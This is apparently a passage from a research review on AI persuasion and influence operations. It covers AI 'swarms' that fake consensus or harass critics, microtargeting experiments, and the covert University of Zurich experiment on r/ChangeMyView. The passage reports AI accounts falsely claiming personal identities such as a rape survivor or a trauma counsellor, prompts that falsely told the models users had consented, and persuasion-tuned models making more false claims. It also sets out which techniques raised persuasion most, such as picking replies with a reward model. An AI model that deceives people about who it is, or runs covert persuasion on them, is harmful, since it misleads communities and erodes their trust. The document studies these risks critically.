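A group that strongly condemns an act may not listen to the arguments of someone accused of it. Members of r/askscience would probably think badly of a scientist who hid a payment from industry. If a company spread a rumour that a bee researcher had hidden such a payment, it might never have to answer the researcher's evidence. An operator who only wanted to start a quarrel could openly break a taboo and let the members fight about it.

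The closest experiment concerns a politician and a broad moral value rather than a specific taboo. *Morally reframed arguments can affect support for political candidates* reported that conservatives who read an attack on Donald Trump's loyalty supported him less than conservatives who read an attack on his fairness. The study measured stated support, not votes. It also compared an attack that fit conservatives' values with one that fit them poorly, but an operator without a norm model might have guessed that loyalty matters to conservatives, or used a third argument that worked just as well.

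Moral language may also make an existing conflict worse. The University of Groningen's *Moral appeals have a behavioral impact* describes a meta-analysis in which Xu and colleagues found that moral appeals influence what people do. Xu suspects that on polarised subjects such as climate policy, these appeals may also make people feel that their identity is under threat and increase hostility between groups, but she has not yet tested this. An operator who wanted division might aim for that hostility, which an honest campaigner would consider a side effect.

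One harm Schroeder and colleagues describe is coordinated harassment, in which thousands of AI accounts direct abuse at a journalist or politician and adjust it to the target's responses. The target may leave public life before moderators work out that the critics are fake. Such a campaign could silence someone without changing any reader's mind. The scenario is a forecast, though, and much of the harm would come from the volume of abuse. Knowing the target's community might make the abuse more hurtful or easier to mistake for real criticism, but the experiments on moral language don't measure either effect.

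### The case that AI could manufacture a consensus

The argument for concern combines two of these routes, passing as a member and misreporting what the group thinks. Schroeder and colleagues define a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled accounts that coordinate towards a shared goal, adapt to responses as they arrive, need little human oversight and can work across platforms. By this definition, the accounts also keep lasting identities and memories and vary what they write, so each could have its own voice.

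Such accounts could introduce a claim in several communities at once and like each other's posts, making it seem that people who normally disagree have reached the same view. Schroeder and colleagues hold that citizens update their opinions based more on what their peers seem to think than on the evidence. People who believe the consensus is real may then repeat the claim, so some of the later support is genuine.

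A crowd's average judgement is often better than an expert's, but only if its members judge independently. If 25 people make independent estimates, each with a typical error of 10 points, the typical error of their average is 10/√25, or 2 points. If one operator writes all 25 estimates, the typical error of the average stays at 10 points, and a reader who took them for 25 independent estimates would be far too confident in the average. Schroeder and colleagues fear that swarms would destroy this independence while appearing to preserve it.

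Bergmanis-Korāts and Chia (2026) make the same case more urgently in *Beyond Spam Bots*, a report from the NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence in Latvia. They warn of the "industrial-scale fabrication of false consensus" and say anyone can build the necessary systems from commercial tools. They see the main target as a society's ability to tell truth from falsehood, whatever the particular lie.

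Bergmanis-Korāts and Chia describe a seven-day AI campaign against a heart medicine as evidence of impact. They report that it reached more than 85,000 people, that 347 real users repeated its claims, and that searches for natural heart supplements rose by 35% in the targeted groups. They do not say whether the campaign ran on live platforms or in a simulation, and they give no comparison group. If the figures describe real people, about 0.4% of those reached repeated the claims, and some of them may already have distrusted the medicine. The rise in searches could have had another cause. The account illustrates how such a campaign might run, but it doesn't show that this one changed behaviour.

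Schroeder and colleagues are more careful and call their predictions "conditional claims". The harm depends on whether platforms reward coordinated posts from unknown sources, and people may respond by moving to smaller communities or relying more on news outlets they can verify. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* calls for research that identifies swarms by observable signs, such as how long the accounts persist and how they divide tasks. Without such signs, it would be hard to measure what a swarm achieved.

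### AI-written appeals to consensus

An advertising experiment offers some evidence that machines write this kind of appeal well. In *LLM-Generated Ads*, Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues (2025) asked 800 Americans which of two advertisements for an invented phone they preferred, one made by people and the other by AI. Each participant saw a pair built on one of four principles. Of the 200 in the consensus group, whose advertisements stressed the phone's popularity, 62.5% chose the AI version.

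The AI advertisements that appealed to the phone's features did nearly as well, at 59.5%. With 200 people in each group, a gap of 3 points could easily be due to chance. The result suggests that the AI advertisements were better in general, more than that the AI was especially good at faking popularity. The images differed as well as the words, and many participants mentioned colour and style when explaining their choice.

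People seemed less likely to prefer the AI advertisement when they recognised it. In the consensus group, 75.5% correctly identified it when asked afterwards. Across all four groups, 71.5% of those who took the AI advertisement for human work had preferred it, compared with 50.3% of those who identified it correctly. The second figure is almost an even split, so it does not support Meguellati and colleagues' conclusion that AI advertisements win even when people recognise them. Some of the difference may also have arisen because people assumed that the advertisement they disliked was the AI's. An operator posing as a community would have more to lose than a phone company if people recognised its messages as AI work.

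Both advertisements in the consensus pair claimed that the phone was popular, so the experiment can't show whether such a claim works better than some other appeal. It also didn't measure whether people believed the claim, changed their view of what others liked, or would have bought the phone. The participants belonged to no particular community, so no local norm was involved. Choosing the nicer of two phone advertisements is also very different from giving up a belief about pesticides because a forum seems to have done so.

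### Replies to the false-consensus argument

Critics can point out that the norm experiments relied on sources people had reason to trust. In Behavioral Scientist's *The Supreme Court Overturned Roe. Will Americans' Views Toward Abortion Change?*, one of the marriage study's researchers suggests that people may have revised their view of the norm because they saw the Court as knowledgeable and trustworthy. The Saudi men got a true figure from researchers, and the Rwandan listeners knew they were hearing a drama. Forum users have no such reason to trust a few unfamiliar accounts.

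This reply is only partly convincing. The expert opinion in Tankard and Paluck's first study was made up, and it changed both perceived norms and private attitudes. A lie can work if people trust its apparent source. But the participants read it in a study, where they had little reason to suspect a trick and nobody contradicted it.

Prentice and Paluck (2020) describe norms as hypotheses that people keep testing against what they observe. For example, hotel guests who want to know whether others reuse their towels may notice how many used ones are on the housekeeping cart. People would therefore quickly see evidence against a false consensus about something visible in daily life. This protection is weaker in a community that exists only online, where members can observe almost nothing but posts. It is weaker still for private opinions. The Saudi men hadn't noticed that the people they lived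 among agreed with them.

Real members may also have influence that newcomers lack. The Association for Psychological Science reports that Paluck and colleagues reduced conflict in 56 New Jersey middle schools by working through certain students, whose influence spread to their peers. Schroeder and colleagues would answer that AI accounts can stay in a community for years and earn a similar position. That would be slow and uncertain, although cheap once the software exists.

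Norm appeals can also have small effects. One of the 17 climate messages told people that about 57% of Americans were angry about the country's inaction and that the number was growing. Its apparent effect on donations and banking promises disappeared once Goldwert and colleagues corrected for the number of comparisons. The message presented a single honest statistic once, whereas a swarm would repeat its claim for months in many voices. That might work better, or it might just make readers suspicious.

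Pressure from outside a group can push people the other way. The McGill Reporter's *Same-sex marriage legalization associated with reduced anti-gay bias in U.S* describes a study in which bias fell faster in states that had legalised same-sex marriage themselves. Inverse reports that in the 15 states that had not done so before the Supreme Court's ruling, anti-gay bias had been falling and then rose. Eric Hehman, one of the researchers, said the data could not explain the backlash, but he suspected people had seen the decision as a threat to their values. Tankard and Paluck found that the same ruling made people think others were more supportive of same-sex marriage. A signal can apparently change what people think the norm is and still leave some of them more hostile to it.

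Accuracy matters to an operator because a tailored message can backfire. Suppose a message that fits the group's values gains *g* points over a generic one, a message that misjudges them loses *l* points, and the operator judges correctly with probability *p*. Tailoring beats the generic message on average only if *pg* is greater than (1 − *p*)*l*, which means *p* must be greater than *l*/(*g* + *l*). If a mistake loses as much as a success gains, the operator has to be right more than half the time. If it loses twice as much, the operator has to be right more than two-thirds of the time. A better norm model would raise *p*, but a chatbot given only a group's name could lower it by describing differences that don't exist, as GPT-5 did when Eriksson and colleagues asked it about students.

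## Survey experiments on tailored messages

Survey experiments can directly measure how much more effective a tailored message is than a generic one. In the largest study of this kind, telling an AI model about the person it was talking to added 0.43 percentage points to an effect of 8.5 points. Other studies have found effects of tailoring ranging from a loss to a large gain, partly because they compared tailored messages against different baselines. Nearly all of these studies tested microtargeting rather than tailoring to a community.

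### When targeting can work

Microtargeting works only if different people respond best to different messages. Suppose the pesticide company has one message about food prices and another about safety tests. Half its readers move 6 points when they read about prices and 4 when they read about safety, and the other half do the opposite. Sending everyone the same message would move readers by 5 points on average, whichever message the company chose. Sending each reader the better one would raise the average to 6, an uplift of 1 point. But if everyone responds more to the safety message, the company should send it to all of them, and knowing more about each reader wouldn't help.

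*Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) cites research suggesting that a political message that persuades one demographic group tends to persuade others by a similar amount, which leaves little to gain from targeting.

### Experiments before language models

The best-known early evidence came from advertising. In 2017 Sandra Matz, Michal Kosinski and colleagues published *Psychological targeting as an effective approach to digital mass persuasion*, which described three Facebook campaigns that reached more than 3.5 million people. The researchers wrote advertisements for particular personalities, such as extraverts or introverts, and aimed them at users whose "likes" suggested that personality. Matched advertisements drew up to 40% more clicks and up to 50% more purchases than mismatched or unpersonalised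 ones.

Dean Eckles and two colleagues objected in 2018 that the researchers had not controlled who saw which advertisement. Facebook's delivery system shows an advertisement to more people like those who have already responded to it. The people who saw the matched version may therefore have differed in more than personality from those who saw the mismatched one, and those differences may explain some of the extra clicks. The campaigns also sold consumer products, and a person can click on an advertisement for a game without changing any belief.

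In *Quantifying the potential persuasive returns to political microtargeting* (2023), Ben Tappin and colleagues tested a set of political advertisements on survey participants and used machine learning to find which worked best for which kind of person. They then compared this matching with other strategies, including sending everyone the single best advertisement. Matching was 70% more effective than the single best advertisement, according to a summary in *Tailored Truths* (Timm, Talele and Haimes, 2025). However, the gain appeared mainly on one of the two policy issues studied, and matching people on more than one trait did not increase it.

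An operator who copied this method would need to test messages on real members of the target audience, which is slow and might expose the operation. A norm model could replace that step only if it predicted which message changes a group's opinions, not just what the group approves of.

### Messages that GPT-4 wrote for one reader

Language models removed the need to write a version for each type of person in advance. Hackenburg and Margetts built a web application that passed each participant's survey answers to GPT-4, which immediately wrote an argument of about 200 words for that person. They recruited 8,587 Americans through Prolific, a website that pays study participants, and asked each for ten facts about themselves, including age, religion, occupation, party and ideology. They then randomly assigned people to one of four conditions: a message based on one to nine of those facts, a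 message based on facts that were wrong for that person, a generic message, or no message.

The generic message was a strong baseline because GPT-4 received much the same instructions as for the tailored messages, only without information about the reader. These included acting as an expert in political persuasion and choosing the arguments, tone and style for the greatest effect.

| Issue | Correctly tailored (pp) | Generic (pp) | Wrongly tailored (pp) |
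|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 8.02 | 6.37 | 8.03 |
| Sanctions on China | 7.29 | 11.94 | 4.21 |
| Support for NATO | 5.62 | 8.37 | 0.96 |
| Renewable energy | 0.41 | 1.07 | 0.14 |
| All four | 4.83 | 6.20 | 3.12 |

The study measured each message's effect as the change in support relative to people who saw no message. Across the four issues, the correctly tailored message did 1.4 points worse than the generic one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A rough calculation from the study's p-value puts the true difference between a loss of 3.6 points and a gain of 0.9. A large gain from this kind of tailoring is therefore unlikely, but the experiment could have missed a small one. Giving GPT-4 nine facts about the reader worked no better than giving it one.

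The wrongly tailored messages had only half the effect of the generic ones, and on NATO they had almost none. An operator who guesses people's traits from patchy data would sometimes tailor messages wrongly. But even perfect data would not have given tailoring an advantage here, because the correctly tailored messages did no better than the generic ones.

Hackenburg offered two explanations in the University of Oxford's *Effectiveness of large language models in political microtargeting assessed in new study*. Tailoring text to individuals may not be very effective, or GPT-4 may not have known how to do it. Hackenburg and Margetts add that a model may reduce a varied group, such as Democrats, to its most typical member and produce stereotyped, off-putting messages. In a small result that fits this idea, people who read a correctly tailored message were 3 points more likely to think an AI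 had written it than people who read the generic one.

*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result with a more resistant audience. GPT-4 argued against what each participant already believed, either about immigration (1,862 Americans) or about teachers bringing their own political and social views into the classroom (1,819). Participants read a generic message, read a message tailored to their survey answers, or had one of two kinds of six-turn conversation with the model. Most of these treatments moved opinions by 2.5 to 4 points. The tailored message had no clear advantage over the generic one, and the study could reliably detect differences larger than about 1.5 points.

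Argyle and colleagues also compared the text of the tailored and generic messages. They converted each message into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the two types formed separate clusters. When they repeated this with one-sentence summaries of the arguments, the clusters overlapped. GPT-4 had apparently changed the presentation to suit the reader while making much the same case. The researchers wanted this because it let them test tailoring without changing the argument, but it makes the experiment weak evidence about an operator who would choose a different argument for each audience.

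### Experiments that found a gain

Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024), in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting in the age of generative artificial intelligence*, tailored advertisements to a single trait, openness to experience, which is roughly a taste for new things over familiar ones. They began with ten real political advertisements from Facebook in the United Kingdom. A language model scored how well each would appeal to open people, and participants filled in a questionnaire on their own openness. The researchers calculated the mismatch between person *i* and advertisement *j* as

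|*z*(openness of *i*) − *z*(openness of *j*)|,

where *z* is the number of standard deviations above or below average. A person 1 SD above average who sees an advertisement 1 SD below average has a mismatch of 2. In studies of 440 and about 800 people, each additional unit of mismatch lowered the advertisement's rating by 0.07 or 0.08 points on a scale from 1 to 5.

Simchon and colleagues then asked GPT-3 and ChatGPT to rewrite advertisements for people high or low in openness, and tested each model's versions on about 800 people. The effect of mismatch shrank to 0.01 points for GPT-3, which was just short of statistical significance, and to 0.03 points for ChatGPT. They argue that small effects matter at scale, and estimate that removing a typical mismatch would persuade another 2,490 people in every 100,000.

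That estimate counts people as persuaded if they rated the advertisement above the middle of the scale. Participants rated how persuasive the advertisements were, but nobody measured whether their political opinions changed. The AI-written versions were also compared only with each other, not with a neutral version. Open people rated an advertisement written for open people as more persuasive than one written for conventional people, but that can't show whether matched messages persuade better than a good generic one.

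Matz and colleagues tested a wider range of traits in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (2024). They had ChatGPT write advertisements for consumer products and appeals for climate action to suit people's personality, politics or moral values. Participants generally found the personalised texts more persuasive than the others. Much of this evidence again comes from people's ratings of the messages.

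Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026), in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, measured how tailored messages affected donations. They sorted Americans into 24 groups by age, gender, politics and religiosity. Each participant saw six short posts for six real cancer charities and could give them some of a 10-cent bonus. Each post was tailored to the reader's group, tailored to a different group, or generic, and was written by either GPT-4.5 or a person. In the first study, with 658 participants, posts tailored to a different group did worse, but those tailored to the reader's group brought no clear gain. In the second, with 642, tailoring did bring a gain.

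Of these experiments, the second study comes closest to comparing a model with a hired local. Its human writers were ordinary Americans who wrote the tailored posts for their own demographic group and had a financial incentive to raise as much as possible. GPT-4.5's posts still attracted larger donations overall, although the differences were small. This suggests that an operator might not need to pay a member of a broad demographic group to write posts aimed at that group. However, a group such as older religious conservative men doesn't share slang or posting rules the way forum regulars do, so a local may still be more useful in a real community.

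The most widely quoted gain in persuasion comes from *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (Salvi, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024), in which participants debated either another person or GPT-4 online. Some opponents received the participant's age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment and politics. When GPT-4 had this information, the odds that participants agreed more with their opponent afterwards were 81.7% higher than when they debated a person who did not have it. The figure in the version published in 2025 is 81.2%.

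An 81.7% increase in the odds means a smaller percentage increase in the share of people who move towards their opponent's view. If 30% would have moved towards a human opponent, the share would rise to about 44%. The 81.7% figure also combines the effect of personal information with the effect of debating GPT-4 instead of a human. Without personal information, GPT-4's odds were 21.3% higher than a human debater's, though that difference was not statistically significant. Dividing 1.817 by 1.213 gives 1.50, so personal information raised GPT-4's odds by about 50%.

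This is still a large gain, but it is very uncertain. The difference between GPT-4 with and without personal information was only just significant (*p* = 0.04), and by a rough calculation the true increase in odds could be anywhere from 2% to 120%. Human debaters' odds were 17.4% lower with the same information than without it, although this too could be chance.

In a study by Timm and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini persuaded people to change their position 51% of the time when it debated them using personal details and invented statistics, compared with 32% for a fixed text by a human writer. Only 33 people took part, and the two conditions differed in author, format, personalisation and honesty, so the result can't show how much the personal details contributed.

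### The largest experiment

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three studies large enough to detect a very small gain from tailoring and to compare it with other ways of making AI more persuasive. Adults in the United Kingdom discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models, which tried to persuade them to agree with a set position. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average. People rated their agreement with that position from 0 to 100 before and after, and a control group had no persuasive conversation.

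The paper's total of 76,977 participants counts some people more than once because they joined more than one study. In all, 42,357 different people took part. *Science*, which published the paper, issued a correction on responses and participants in February 2026.

The researchers gave the models personal information in three ways. In the first study, they added the person's initial opinion and stated reasons for it to the model's prompt. In the second, they fine-tuned models on earlier conversations, about half of which came with the person's opinion, reasons and nine other facts such as age, party and political knowledge. In the second and third studies, they used a reward model, a separate model trained on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. The chatbot drafted at least 12 replies at each turn, and the reward model selected the one with the highest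 predicted effect, with or without the personal information.

Together, the personalisation methods added 0.43 points (confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64). Conversations without personal information moved opinions by 8.5 points, so personalisation made them about 5% more effective. The paper's 11 separate estimates ranged from −0.20 to 0.94 points. Fine-tuning on personalised conversations added only 0.02 points by itself, while giving the reward model the personal information added 0.89 points on open models.

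Other changes mattered more.

| Change | Gain (pp) | Effect before the change (pp) |
|---|---|---|
| Giving the model personal information | 0.43 | 8.5 |
| Choosing replies with a reward model, open models | 2.32 | 7.3 |
| Choosing replies with a reward model, commercial models | 0.63 | 9.8 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 2.29 | 8.3 |
| Training a model with ten times the computing power (predicted) | 1.59 | 10.6 |
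| Using the March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 one | 3.50 | about 9 |

The reward model made Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, raising its effect by 51%, from 5.9 to 9.0 points. An operator could run a model of that size on a laptop, where no company's safeguards would apply. Building the reward model is harder, since it needs tens of thousands of conversations in which people report their opinions before and after. Telling a model to use more facts takes one sentence and increases persuasion five times as much as using personal information does.

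Hackenburg and colleagues tested that instruction alongside six other strategies. They compared each with a basic prompt to be as persuasive as possible. They also counted the checkable factual claims the models made.

| Instruction to the model | Gain over the basic prompt (pp) | Claims per conversation, third study |
|---|---|---|
| Give facts and evidence | 2.29 | 21.8 |
| Use any of the other strategies | 1.37 | 12.4 |
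| Argue as in a parliamentary debate | 1.26 | 12.8 |
| Show that other people agree | 0.04 | 12.0 |
| Tell stories | −0.02 | 6.9 |
| Appeal to the person's moral values | −0.78 | 2.1 |
| Draw out the person's views before arguing | −1.53 | 2.4 |

In the third study, models given the basic prompt made 4.3 claims per conversation. Strategies that produced more claims were generally more persuasive, by about 0.3 points for each additional claim.

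One exception is the instruction that told models to show that other people held the position, especially people similar or important to the participant. This is the part of the study most closely related to knowledge of community norms. Across the three studies, the instruction did no better than the basic prompt. In the third, it produced nearly as many claims as the debate instruction, but participants' final agreement was 2.1 points lower. Facts about what other people think may persuade less than facts about the issue.

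This result suggests that citing norms is a poor way to persuade, but the experiment did not test what a norm model would add. The prompt supplied no data on what people like the participant believed. The participants also had little reason to trust a chatbot's description of their peers. And a single chatbot can't imitate the many agreeing accounts that Schroeder and colleagues fear.

Greater persuasiveness came with more errors. An AI fact-checker, whose ratings agreed well with those of professionals, rated 81% of the models' claims as accurate. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts, its accuracy fell from 78% under other instructions to 62%. GPT-4.5's claims also became less accurate. The reward model lowered the accuracy of open models by about 2 points.

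The falsehoods do not seem to have caused the persuasion. When the researchers told one model to invent information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Models may simply make more errors when they produce many claims quickly. An influence operation would gain from the volume of claims and misinform its targets whether or not it intended to lie.

Combining the most effective model, prompt, training and personalisation produced an estimated effect of 15.9 points, and 26.1 among people who were initially opposed. Personalisation probably accounted for a small part of that total. In the first study, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's immediate effect remained a month later.

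In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in experiments run during the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 national elections in Canada and Poland, using chatbots that argued for a candidate. According to Scimex's *Can AI chatbots be used to influence voters?*, the chatbots seemed most effective with people who had opposed the chatbot's candidate, and factual arguments worked better than discussion of personality. The chatbots got some facts wrong even though the researchers had told them to be truthful. The Polish results suggest that factual arguments also work outside English-speaking countries.

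### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement between studies comes from what they compared the tailored message with. In Hackenburg and Margetts's results on NATO, correctly tailored messages did 4.7 points better than messages tailored to the wrong kind of person, but 2.8 points worse than the generic message. A researcher who ran only the first comparison would have reported a large benefit from targeting. Simchon and colleagues' experiments also compare better matches with worse ones, and the well-known figure from Salvi and colleagues uses a human debater as its baseline.

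*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies with 17,422 participants and found almost no average difference in persuasiveness between language models and the human persuaders they were compared with (0.02 SD). But the results varied widely between studies, so if a model outperforms people in one experiment, we can infer little about what personal data contributed.

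Studies also differ in whether they measured persuasion or asked people to estimate it. A reader can admire an advertisement for sounding like them and still disagree with it. Hölbling and colleagues warn that ratings of a message may overstate its effect. Simchon and colleagues defend their ratings by citing a correlation of 0.41 with people's attitudes or intentions. At that level, ratings would account for only about 17% of the variation in those outcomes, so tailoring could easily raise ratings without changing many opinions.

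The choice of personal information probably matters too, although the pattern is unclear. Hackenburg and colleagues supplied people's reasons for their opinions and found a gain of less than 1 point, even though knowing those reasons should help a persuader more than knowing someone's age, because they reveal which objection to answer. In a conversation, people usually state their objections, so a chatbot that starts without this information soon gets it. The writer of a single post can't learn from replies in this way and might gain more from knowing the audience in advance. Hackenburg and Margetts tested single messages and found no such advantage, but they gave GPT-4 only demographic and political facts.

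Most of the experiments were also too small to detect a gain of 0.43 points reliably. Under the assumptions in the earlier pesticide example, that would take about 53,000 people per group. Recording people's opinions beforehand reduces that number considerably, but not to the few hundred or few thousand that most studies recruited. A significant gain in a small study is often an overestimate, because a small effect reaches significance only when chance inflates it.

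These differences explain some of the apparent conflict between the findings on changed opinions. A true gain of about half a point would fall within Hackenburg and Margetts's range and would have been too small for Argyle and colleagues to detect. Salvi and colleagues' result suggests a larger gain, but its range extends almost to zero. The best estimate for personalised political persuasion with the models of 2023 to 2025 is therefore a small gain, probably under 1 point in a survey.

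Hackenburg and colleagues note that even effects this small can have important consequences at scale. Personalisation costs an operator little once the software exists, so it may be worth adding for a gain of half a point. But scale also multiplies the effect of the generic message, which provides about 95% of the total, so preventing an operator from using personal data would leave nearly all of the total effect in place.

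### What the experiments leave untested

None of these experiments compared a message that fitted a real community's norms with an equally good generic one. They tailored messages to facts about a person, and the broadest of those facts, such as party or religion, apply to millions of people who share few rules about how to write or argue. Argyle and colleagues allow that some hard-to-obtain background information might still make a message much more persuasive. An unwritten taboo in a small community could be an example, but their study provides no evidence either way.

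The generic messages may also have suited their audiences unusually well. Almost all the participants were American or British, so the models' usual lean towards American values roughly matched their own. In Nigeria or India, the same generic message might do worse and tailoring might help more, but the models would also tailor messages badly more often. It is not known which effect would be larger, and experiments in the United States and the United Kingdom cannot settle the question.

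The participants were paid for their attention. Someone scrolling through a forum decides within seconds whether to read a post, and a familiar tone might persuade them to read it. An experiment that shows everyone the message would not measure this benefit. It also would not measure how much harder it is to hold a long conversation with someone who isn't being paid. Hackenburg and colleagues consider this difficulty perhaps the most important limit on AI persuasion outside surveys, since their most effective conversations were long and full of information.

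The experiments also did not measure whether tailoring helps a fake account avoid exposure. Hackenburg and colleagues even told participants in the consent form that they might talk to an AI. An account banned for a clumsy post has no effect on later readers, so avoiding a ban could matter more than half a point of extra persuasion.

Finally, the models were older than those an operator could use now. The newest that Hackenburg and colleagues tested dated from early 2025, and two versions of GPT-4o of about the same size differed in persuasiveness by more than eight times the gain from personalisation. Better models might use personal information more effectively, but they might also write better generic messages. Hackenburg and Margetts, in *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), expected later experiments to find advantages that theirs had not. The 0.43-point gain from personalisation supports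 them so far, although it is much smaller than the gains from training and prompting that need no information about the reader.

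## Field experiments on tailored persuasion

Field experiments test messages on people who are using a website for their own reasons and can ignore the messages. The experiment closest to testing knowledge of community norms ran secretly on a Reddit forum. Comments from a model trained to match the forum's norms persuaded about half as many people as generic comments, though the gap may have had little to do with norms. Two other experiments, one with advertisements on Meta's platforms and one with a purpose-built chatbot, show that much of a message's effect can disappear in ordinary use.

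### The covert experiment on r/ChangeMyView

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich used AI accounts to argue with people on r/ChangeMyView, a forum where users earn a delta for changing a poster's view. The researchers did not tell the forum's almost 4 million users about the experiment. The extended abstract *Can AI Change Your View?* describes it.

The researchers' software discarded new posts that required knowledge of events after 2023. It randomly assigned the rest to one of three arms, or versions of the treatment, keeping the arms balanced by topic and reading difficulty. In the personalised arm, a language model read the poster's last 100 posts and comments and guessed their gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics. In every arm, models then drafted 16 replies, and an AI judge chose one by comparing them in pairs, as in a knockout tournament.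 An account posted the winning reply after a random delay, typically about 15 minutes. The researchers say that one of them reviewed every comment for harmful content.

| Arm | What the writer had | Model | Comments that won a delta | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised | The post and guesses about the poster | GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B | 18.0% | 13–25% |
| Generic | The post | The same three | 16.8% | 12–23% |
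| Community-aligned | The post, after fine-tuning on winning comments | GPT-4o | 9.0% | 5–14% |
| Human commenters | The post | None | 2.7% | 2–3% |

The community-aligned arm tested norm matching. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on comments that had won deltas before the experiment, so that it would pick up the forum's writing style and implicit norms. Unlike ValueScope, which learned from the votes of all a forum's members, this model learned from the choices of posters who had asked people to challenge them.

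All three arms did far better than the human average, but that average includes comments people wrote in seconds, while each AI comment was the best of 16 drafts. The researchers also compared the arms with users who had commented at least 30 times in a year. The community-aligned arm had a higher success rate than about 88% of these users, and the generic arm had a higher rate than about 98%, so an operator with an ordinary chatbot and no norm model would already have been among the most persuasive people on the forum.

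### How strong the evidence against norm matching is

The researchers analysed 478 posts but did not report how many were in each arm. The following is a rough calculation, not one of theirs. If the arms were about equal, each had 159 posts, so the generic comments won about 27 deltas and the community-aligned ones about 14. The difference is 7.8 percentage points, and its standard error is

√(0.168 × 0.832/159 + 0.090 × 0.910/159) ≈ 0.037, or 3.7 points.

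The true difference could therefore be anywhere from about 0.5 to 15 points. The result is barely significant at the 5% level (*p* ≈ 0.04), and two more deltas for the community-aligned comments would have made it non-significant. Three arms also allow three comparisons, which makes it more likely that one of them looks significant by chance. The experiment is fairly good evidence that this kind of norm matching did not make comments much more persuasive, and weak evidence that it made them less persuasive.

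The researchers observed a 1.2-point advantage for personalised comments over generic ones, but the same method gives a range of about −7 to 9.5 points, which is too wide to tell whether personalisation helped. If the true advantage were 1.2 points, they would have needed about 15,600 posts in each arm to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

The arms also differed in more than norms, since the judge could choose among drafts from three models in the generic arm but only one in the community-aligned arm. Fine-tuning may have made that one model's arguments less convincing. It taught GPT-4o to write like successful human commenters, but people may find a chatbot that hasn't been fine-tuned more convincing, as the crowd workers in Dönmez and Falenska's study did. A cleaner test would have one model answer the same kinds of post with and without a description of the forum's norms.

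Another problem is that the researchers dropped 583 of the 1,061 posts the accounts had commented on because those posts were later deleted. Random assignment keeps the remaining arms comparable only if deletion was unrelated to the reply, but a poster might delete a post because a comment was irritating or embarrassingly convincing. If none of the deleted posts had produced a delta, the success rate across all three arms would fall from about 15% to 7%, and the gap between the generic and community-aligned arms would shrink to about 3.5 points. The lower rate is close to the 7.7% implied by the totals in The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*, which gives 137 deltas for 1,783 comments.

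The choice of forum probably favoured the generic comments. People post on r/ChangeMyView because they are willing to reconsider, and they can award a delta for even a small change of view. No one followed up to see whether the changes lasted. The forum's rules require every direct reply to challenge some part of the post, which a chatbot can do in an orderly, civil way without being trained on the forum. A norm model would help more on a forum with more unusual customs. Readers of r/askscience haven't asked anyone to change their minds about pesticides, so the pesticide company should expect to persuade a much smaller share of them with either kind of comment.

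The researchers wrote the abstract while the experiment was still running and later decided not to publish a full paper. They therefore never explained how the results differed by model or why so many posts disappeared.

### How the comments sounded

After the experiment became public, the forum's moderators released an archive of the comments. In *How Far Did They Go?*, Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) used a language model to label 1,532 of them. About 75% cited outside sources and 65% claimed personal experience, whereas earlier studies found that most human counter-arguments on the forum made no claim to authority. Only two of the 1,532 comments appealed to the forum's own rules or standards. The share containing some disagreement was 93%, much higher than among human comments, although the rule about direct replies may explain part of that gap.

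The comments were apparently quite different from those of ordinary members, but the Zurich researchers report that no user ever suggested an AI had written them. The accounts also collected more than 10,000 points of karma, Reddit's measure of how much other users like someone's comments. So an outsider didn't need to write like a member to pass as one on this forum. The archive doesn't record which arm each comment came from, so nobody can check whether the community-aligned comments sounded more like members' comments or attracted less suspicion. Jaidka and Ahmed also based their description of human comments on other studies, not on comments from the same threads.

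According to CMV Mod Team (2025), in *META*, Reddit itself had already removed some of the accounts for breaking its terms of service, but 13 were still active when the moderators told their members. The moderators did not explain how Reddit had identified the accounts it removed. A platform can check how an account was created or how often it posts, and matching a forum's tone would not hide those signs.

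In 43% of the comments, the AI claimed a personal identity or experience, which was necessarily false. The models probably did this in more than one of the experiment's three arms, since a single arm could not account for 43% of the comments unless it was much larger than the others. The Decoder, however, suggests that they did it as part of the personalised arm. Invented experience may explain some of the AI's success, and it requires no knowledge of the forum. The researchers did not vary it, so they could not measure how much it helped.

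### Consent and consequences

The forum bans undisclosed AI comments, and the researchers contacted its moderators only after finishing the experiment. Their instructions to the models falsely stated that users had given informed consent. One account posed as a survivor of statutory rape and another as a trauma counsellor. The moderators told members about the experiment in April 2025. They also objected that the researchers had switched from the "values based arguments" approved by the university's ethics commission to personalised and fine-tuned ones without consulting the commission.

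The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning but considered the risks minimal and the findings important. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reported that Reddit was preparing legal action. The ethics commission said it would require researchers to coordinate with communities before future studies of this kind. That protects forum users, but it probably means a better test of norm matching will have to use people who know they are in a study. The moderators pointed to an alternative used by OpenAI, which had tested persuasion on a downloaded copy of the forum's data without involving its users.

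### Tailored advertisements on Meta

Researchers can use advertising to test tailored text on the public without fake accounts. In *How Persuasive Are LLMs in the Wild?*, El Fraihi, Amieur and colleagues (2026) used three language models to write advertisements for articles in the *Guardian*, a British newspaper, then ran the best ones for one travel article on Meta's platforms in the United Kingdom. The advertisements targeted four groups: women, men, adults aged 18 to 24, and adults aged 55 or over.

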